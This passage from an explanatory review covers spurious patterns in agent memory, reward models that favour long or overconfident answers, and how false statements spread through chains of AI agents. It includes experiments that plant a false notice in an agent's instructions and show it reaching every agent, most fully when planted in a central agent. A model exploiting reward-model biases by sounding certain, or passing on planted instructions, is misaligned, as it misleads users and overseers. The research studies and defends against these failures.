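For the second check, an intervention, the researchers edited records so that the confounder stayed fixed in some and varied in others. They counted an association as spurious if it appeared only when the confounder varied. In the household and science tasks, they could replay the events in a simulator. For the conversations and shopping, a language model rewrote the records and a second one checked them for contradictions, which is less reliable than a simulator. When the confounder was missing from the data, they used a related variable instead. They kept 21,972 associations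 that passed both checks and placed them in the agents' memories.

The table gives the household results for the language model Qwen3.6-27B, alone and with the memory system AriGraph. The last three rows show how often the model's reasoning relied on a misleading pattern.

| | No memory | AriGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original tasks | 51.9% | 86.2% |
| Recorded confounder | 10.6% | 52.7% |
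| Unrecorded confounder | 7.3% | 77.4% |
| Collider bias | 15.8% | 45.8% |

Memory made the agent much better at ordinary tasks but also exposed it to the misleading patterns. The difference between agents with and without memory partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers put the patterns only in memory. But the agent with memory often used them, and one misleading record could affect several later decisions. The errors can spread further when agents exchange messages.

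*The Trap of Trajectory* also proposes a fix called CAMEL. Memory systems often represent each record as a list of numbers. CAMEL subtracts the average of the records written in the same situation, which removes much of what they share, such as the room the agent was in. When the agent retrieves records, CAMEL ranks lower those whose relevance depends heavily on the situation rather than their content. With AriGraph and Llama 4, it reduced reliance on unrecorded confounders in the household tasks from 61.8% to 42.5% and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 83.2%. The agent still followed many of the misleading patterns.

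### How a reward model passes on a preference for length

Developers often train chatbots with the help of a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. A longer answer often contains more useful information, so length can help the reward model predict people's choices. The reward model may then score an answer higher just for being longer.

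Suppose a reward model adds one point per 100 words to an answer's real quality. A good 100-word answer with a quality of 5 scores 6, while a worse 400-word answer with a quality of 4 scores 8. A common training method aims for these probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

The setting β limits how far the language model can move from its original behaviour. If the model originally wrote the two answers equally often and β is 1, the worse answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the better one, so the model will choose it about 88% of the time. This is error propagation, because the reward model's mistake passes into the language model and remains there even after the developers stop using the reward model.

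To measure reliance on such features, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) took answers and exaggerated one feature at a time, for instance by adding redundant phrases. On average, the features correlated positively with the choices of trained preference models (+0.36) but slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12). *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models scored close to chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style.

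Newer reward models can be biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model had to choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one of about 184 words. The correct answer had about 171 words in one version and 477 in another. An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was long, but did no better than chance when it was short. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, chose the correct answer less often when it was long.

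All five reward models also scored a direct wrong answer higher than a wrong answer that began by expressing uncertainty. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained with such a reward model could learn to sound certain even when its answer is likely to be wrong, which would make its errors harder for users to notice.

Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers by removing the direction corresponding to each bias from the model's internal representation, as P-ClArC does for image models. This was less effective against the biases toward flattery and toward the style of particular language models, neither of which corresponded to a single direction.

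### When a repair moves the bias

In an experiment on a small Llama model, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted points for length:

new score = original score − λ × (number of tokens/100)

With λ set to 4, a 300-token answer lost 12 points and a 100-token answer lost 4 (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed too much confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at about their original levels.

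The researchers argue that training pressure moved from length to confidence, which the reward model also favoured. Part of the result may have a simpler cause, since leaving out doubts and explanations also shortens responses. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have concluded that the fix had worked.

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can show whether the repair removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training with the repaired model changes the answers the language model writes, and the harm may appear only in those new answers. As with the correction cascades at Google, developers have to test the two models together. The researchers recommend measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness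 of the answers the language model writes after training. They reviewed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to show that its repair had removed a bias without creating another problem.

### Do larger models and more data remove shortcuts?

Earlier research had found that larger models could do worse on minority groups when developers gave those groups extra weight in training. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that with ordinary training, greater size either improved results on the worst-performing group or made no difference. On photographs of land birds and waterbirds, a pre-trained network with 152 layers made about 18% less error on that group than one with 18 layers. Larger pre-trained language models also did better on the worst group in MultiNLI. But size made little difference on photographs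 of faces, or for networks that had not been pre-trained.

More recent experiments are less encouraging. In the study of sentence structure, going from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy on paraphrased questions from 0.53 to 0.84. But when questions put the training words into a structure from another subject, accuracy fell by 0.51 for the smallest model and 0.54 for the largest. The models that learned about invented people ranged from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones relied on the surname shortcut no less than the smaller ones. These models are tiny by current standards. The SimpleQA results suggest that much larger models still make confident errors of this kind, but they do not show whether size makes the errors more or less common.

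There is some contrary evidence from 2025. The reversals that Salaudeen and colleagues found in specialised models did not appear in general-purpose image-text models. Broad pre-training may explain the difference, but so may earlier exposure to the images.

More data helps only if it weakens the shortcut. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, adding examples from the same source makes the model's confidence in the correlation more stable, including for exceptions to it. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work in which the robustness of pre-trained language models depended on the number of counterexamples in the training data. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying sentence structures within each subject.

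A better overall score can also hide greater reliance on a shortcut. For a multimodal model, which takes both images and text, a researcher can check this by asking medical questions with and without the image, much as Gururangan and colleagues hid the first sentence. Consider two invented models answering questions with four choices:

| | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 75% | 65% |
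| Larger model | 85% | 80% |

Guessing would score 25%, so both models can answer many of the questions from the text alone. Some of that may be legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms are real evidence, but the wording of the choices may also reveal the answer. The larger model scores higher, but the image adds only five percentage points to its score, compared with ten for the smaller model. The researcher could test whether either model uses the image when it is available by keeping the text the same and substituting an image that calls for a different answer.

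## Since 2023: errors passed along chains of AI agents

Developers now often connect several language models, so that one agent gathers information, another writes and a third reviews the result. If one agent has learned a shortcut or stored a misleading record, its mistakes can reach the others through its messages.

### How a false sentence gets through

When ordinary software receives the wrong kind of input, such as a word where it expects a number, it usually stops or reports a fault, but a false sentence doesn't cause such a fault. Suppose an agent misreads a patient's record and writes that the patient takes 50 mg of a medicine each day, when the dose is 5 mg. A second agent uses this message to write a treatment plan, and a third turns the plan into a letter. All the messages are grammatical and in the right format, so the software runs normally. The third agent never receives the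 original record, so it can't check the dose against it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, distinguish two kinds of error in such messages. A factuality error contradicts the facts. A faithfulness error contradicts the material the agent received or is not supported by it. The first agent in the example makes both errors. The second agent's plan is faithful to the message it received but still wrong about the dose, so checking the plan against that message would find nothing wrong. An agent can also rely on an error without repeating it. For example, the plan might include a blood test that makes sense only at the higher dose, which a search for "50 mg" would miss.

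In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of how language models respond to false medical statements. According to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), they took real hospital discharge summaries and added one invented recommendation to each. One summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk". Becker's Hospital Review reported that the researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios.

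The models often repeated the false advice. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that they accepted mistakes in discharge notes more often than those in social media conversations. HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reported that they also accepted more false claims when the text appealed to an authority, but fewer when it used most other kinds of misleading argument. Larger models tended to do better, with exceptions.

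One of the researchers, Eyal Klang, said in HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that a claim's wording affects these models more than its correctness does. If so, the models may be using professional wording as a shortcut, since it usually accompanies sound advice.

Published accounts differ on the size of the study. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The researchers tested how models respond to a false statement in a prompt, which shows how an error can enter a chain of agents but not how far along the chain it would be passed.

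### Five ways to arrange agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams. It tested 260 configurations, which combined five arrangements of agents with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, repairing software and using a computer's command line. Every configuration had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, which teams had to divide among their agents.

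The five arrangements were:

- **Single:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** one agent, the orchestrator, assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** the agents discuss the task over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the work, but the other agents can also exchange some messages directly.

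| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average number of turns | Trace-level amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |

The last column, calculated here from the share of tasks completed, is the task-level error ratio:

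task-level ratio = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

The paper gives task-level ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than these averages suggest. Either way, failed tasks increase far less than the trace-level factors might lead a reader to expect.

### What the factor of 17.2 measures

The trace-level factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues calculated it from the text the agents produced while working, not from the number of wrong answers. The single agent failed 53% of the tasks, so a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as many. A factor of 17.2 therefore can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as many tasks.

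The researchers attribute the high factor to the lack of any check on independent agents, whose mistakes go straight into the combined answer. But they also report that these agents had no coordination failures, because they did not communicate, so it is unclear what the extra work consisted of.

Kim and colleagues used a regression to test which properties of a team predicted its performance. Once they controlled for other coordination measures, such as the number of messages per turn, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on performance (p = 0.658). Its effect also did not depend significantly on the number of tools in the task (p = 0.332). Higher amplification was associated with worse performance on tasks where a single agent already did well (p = 0.022), but this result was not significant after correction for the number of effects tested.

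The regression could easily have missed a real effect, because the researchers gave each arrangement one amplification factor for all six sets of tasks and so had only five values to compare. The factors work better as a rough description of the arrangements than as a predictor of how often a team will fail.

### Tasks that suit a team and tasks that don't

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams completed 63.1% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for single agents, a relative improvement of 80.8%. On Minecraft planning, teams of independent agents completed 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for single agents, a relative loss of 70.0%. Across all teams and tasks, the average change was a loss of 0.3%.

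The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could study regulation while others read company filings or assessed business operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that must happen in order, and a single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent. Messages between the agents also used up part of the budget they needed for reasoning. Much of the loss may therefore have come from the work of coordinating the agents rather than from errors passed between them.

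The study's most robust finding was that adding agents brought little or no benefit once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. On software repair, where most models were above that level, all four kinds of team did 2% to 15% worse than single agents. More capable models would reach the threshold on more kinds of task. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers used only 20 tasks per configuration for software repair and for command-line tasks.

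### A planted statement in six frameworks

Completion rates don't show which agents relied on a particular error. Xie and colleagues followed a single false statement through six frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. They gave the first agent instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. They recorded the share of agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it.

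In five of the six frameworks, the false statement reached every agent, even in some where one agent had the role of reviewer. How it spread depended on the connections:

- In a chain, the agents adopted the statement one after another.
- In a star, where a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, it spread suddenly once the central agent had adopted it.
- In a mesh, where the agents share their messages with the whole group, it reached nearly everyone within three steps.

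How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In LangGraph and CrewAI, two of the star frameworks, an error planted in the central agent affected 100% of the system. An error planted in an outer agent affected only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

To explain the spread, Xie and colleagues used a model similar to those for infectious disease. The probability that an agent newly adopts the statement in one round is

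1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)…(1 − βsₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the probabilities that each of the k agents sending messages has already adopted the statement, and β is the probability that a message from one that has adopted it leads the recipient to adopt it too. The researchers estimated β at 0.37 for decentralised systems, so an agent that receives the statement from one other agent has a 37% chance of adopting it. If it receives the statement from three, the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. All three messages may go back to the same notice, in which case the extra messages add no evidence.

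In each round, an agent that has adopted the statement also has a probability δ of abandoning it, estimated at only 0.025 for decentralised systems. The model predicts that a small error will grow if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where A is a table of which agents send messages to which, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. For four agents that all exchange messages, ρ(A) is 3, so the left side is 1.11, far above 0.025. But in a strictly one-way chain ρ(A) is zero. The rule then predicts no growth, although the statement can still pass from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe the rule as a heuristic and warn against using it to guarantee safety.

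The planted notice was a demanding test because it was part of an agent's instructions, and developers train language models to follow instructions. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final output. The main exception was a set of logic and calculation problems in the framework MetaGPT, where the claim reached the output in 46.7% of runs. The 100% figures therefore show that a team of agents can fail to correct an error from a trusted source, but they don't measure how often an ordinary mistake will spread.

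### Blocking a claim between agents

Xie and colleagues propose checking messages before they reach the next agent. Their program splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that agree and returns conflicting ones to the sender for correction. Depending on the settings, it either labels the remaining claims as uncertain or checks them against an outside source. It also records where each claim came from, so people can trace an error to its origin.

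In tests on three frameworks, this kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how strictly the program checked. When agents reviewed their own messages instead, the figure was 32%. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens for each usable result, compared with 13,000 for self-review.

When the researchers kept the step that detected false claims but removed the step that blocked them, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. A reviewing agent that can point out a mistake but can't stop other agents from using it may be similarly ineffective.

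The program depends on the accuracy of its confirmed claims. If it confirmed a false one, it would let through other claims that agreed with it and send back true ones that conflicted with it. The researchers also built the collection of facts that the program checked claims against, and a hospital or company might not have one as suitable.

Checking for errors early limits how much work the agents have to redo. In a test on one workflow, the agents had done one round of work based on the error when it was corrected at the second step. By the sixth step, they had done an average of 3.9 rounds.

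### Predicting spread from single agents

Testing every possible error in a complete workflow is expensive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict how a workflow would respond from measurements of its individual agents. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), works as follows:

1. The researchers run the workflow twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
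2. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. It gives separate scores from 0 to 1 for factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevant content.
3. For each agent, the researchers estimate how strongly changes in its source material and incoming messages affect its input, and how strongly changes in its input affect its output.
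4. They combine these effects along the connections in the workflow to predict the change in the final answer.

The two relationships in the third step are

change in input = A × (changes in source material and incoming messages)

change in output = M × (change in input)

A and M are tables of numbers estimated separately for each agent (this A is unrelated to the table of connections in the infection model). They need several entries because one kind of error can lead to another. For example, a false fact can lead an agent to write about an irrelevant subject.

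Suppose, in an invented chain of three agents with only one kind of error, that a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.8. The first agent passes on half of that change, or 0.4. The second passes on 90% of what it receives, or 0.36, and the third passes on half of that, so the predicted change in the final answer is 0.18. If the error also reached the third agent's output by another route that contributed 0.10, the total would be 0.28.

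Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three Qwen models. They compared it with direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted change and leaves out the agents in between.

| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
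| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The rank correlation shows how well each method ordered the test conditions by their measured susceptibility, which is the size of the final change relative to the planted one. REPA averaged 0.84 and direct regression 0.47, but REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change. A developer could use REPA to decide which of two workflows needs attention first, but not to estimate how much damage an error would do. Susceptibility also doesn't measure the probability of a wrong answer, because a message can change considerably without changing the conclusion.

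Accuracy varied by subject. On questions about DNA, REPA had a rank correlation of 0.93 and an average error of 0.02. On photosynthesis, the correlation was still 0.82, but the average error was 0.39.

The measurements may be biased. The language model that scored the changes also received information about the planted error, though it was instructed not to treat this as evidence. If the information influenced its scores for both the individual agents and the final answers, REPA's predictions would look more accurate than they are. The method also adds up effects, which suits some workflows better than others. A sum can't represent a majority vote among three agents well, because one wrong vote may change nothing and two may reverse the result. All six workflows were fixed in advance, so the study did not test agents that choose their own next step or decide whom to consult.

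### When voting, checking and retrieval reduce errors

Yu and colleagues also measured accuracy on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same planted factual error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had the right information, so they could correct the error or outweigh it.

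The arrangement of the agents affected accuracy even when the error was shared. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with rounds of feedback. The largest model was the most accurate before the researchers planted any errors, but its teams' accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

Voting helps most when agents make different mistakes, but the research on correlated errors found that even models from different companies often make the same ones. Agents that all read the same altered discharge note may well repeat its error.

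Voting is also harder to use when the work has many steps, because an agent may have acted on a mistake before anyone votes. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results in which a team of five agents did well on short programming problems, where each agent could attempt the whole problem and the group could discard bad answers. They also cite research in which debate between agents did not reliably beat taking the most common of several answers from one agent.

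In their own experiments, teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where the answers were structured numbers that agents could easily verify. Independent agents made 4.6% more errors than single agents. Centralised teams left out information from earlier steps at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 24.1% for independent agents.

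These checks did not lead to many more completed tasks. Decentralised teams were about one percentage point ahead of single agents, and centralised and hybrid teams were slightly behind. One likely reason is that the agents spent so much of a fixed budget on communication. More communication can also create new mistakes. The rate of misunderstood messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

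Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to an agent's input, can supply evidence that the other agents lack. Yu and colleagues used REPA to choose one agent to receive the documents. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in a workflow without retrieval, and token use was 16% higher. Sending the documents to every agent used considerably more tokens than sending them to one. Accuracy was two points higher with one of the newer models, four points lower with the other, and more than two points higher with the oldest model.

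The researchers planted no errors in this test, so it shows that retrieval improved ordinary answers but not that it stopped a false statement from spreading. The documents also came from the collection supplied with the questions, where useful evidence is easier to find than on the open web. If the collection had contained a false statement, retrieval could have introduced that error instead of correcting it.

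### Auditing the whole chain

Companies often build products on a general-purpose model from another firm and add their own instructions, filters, data and staff procedures. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that many safety evaluations test the model or the other parts separately, with too little attention to how they interact. They call the effects that build up across these technical and organisational parts a "cascade", and want auditors to study it as well as test the model.

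Suppose a hospital's transcription program records the wrong dose, another company's program copies it into a summary, and an insurer's agent uses the summary to approve a treatment. The second company could truthfully report that its program summarises records accurately, and the insurer could report that its agent decides correctly when the summary is correct. Neither company's tests would show that the hospital's error can reach the insurer's decision.

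An auditor could plant the same false dose at different points in the chain and follow it to the decision, as Xie and colleagues did with central and outer agents. Running the task with a single agent too would show whether the chain makes more errors or only passes them on. The auditor would also need to include the staff, since a pharmacist might catch the wrong dose or approve it because the summary looks reliable.

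The experiments by Kim, Xie, Yu and their colleagues all used laboratory tasks. The Mount Sinai researchers used real hospital records but added the false statements themselves. None of these studies measured how often errors spread through agent chains in everyday use. Neumann and Singh write that cascades already cause problems in deployed systems, and they describe cascades in terms of both the components and the people involved.

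The Tempe crash is a documented case from a public road, although the car's components were not language models. Investigators could trace the errors from classification to predicted path to braking because the car had recorded each stage. An auditor tracing errors through a chain of agents would need the messages between them, including those that passed through other companies' software.
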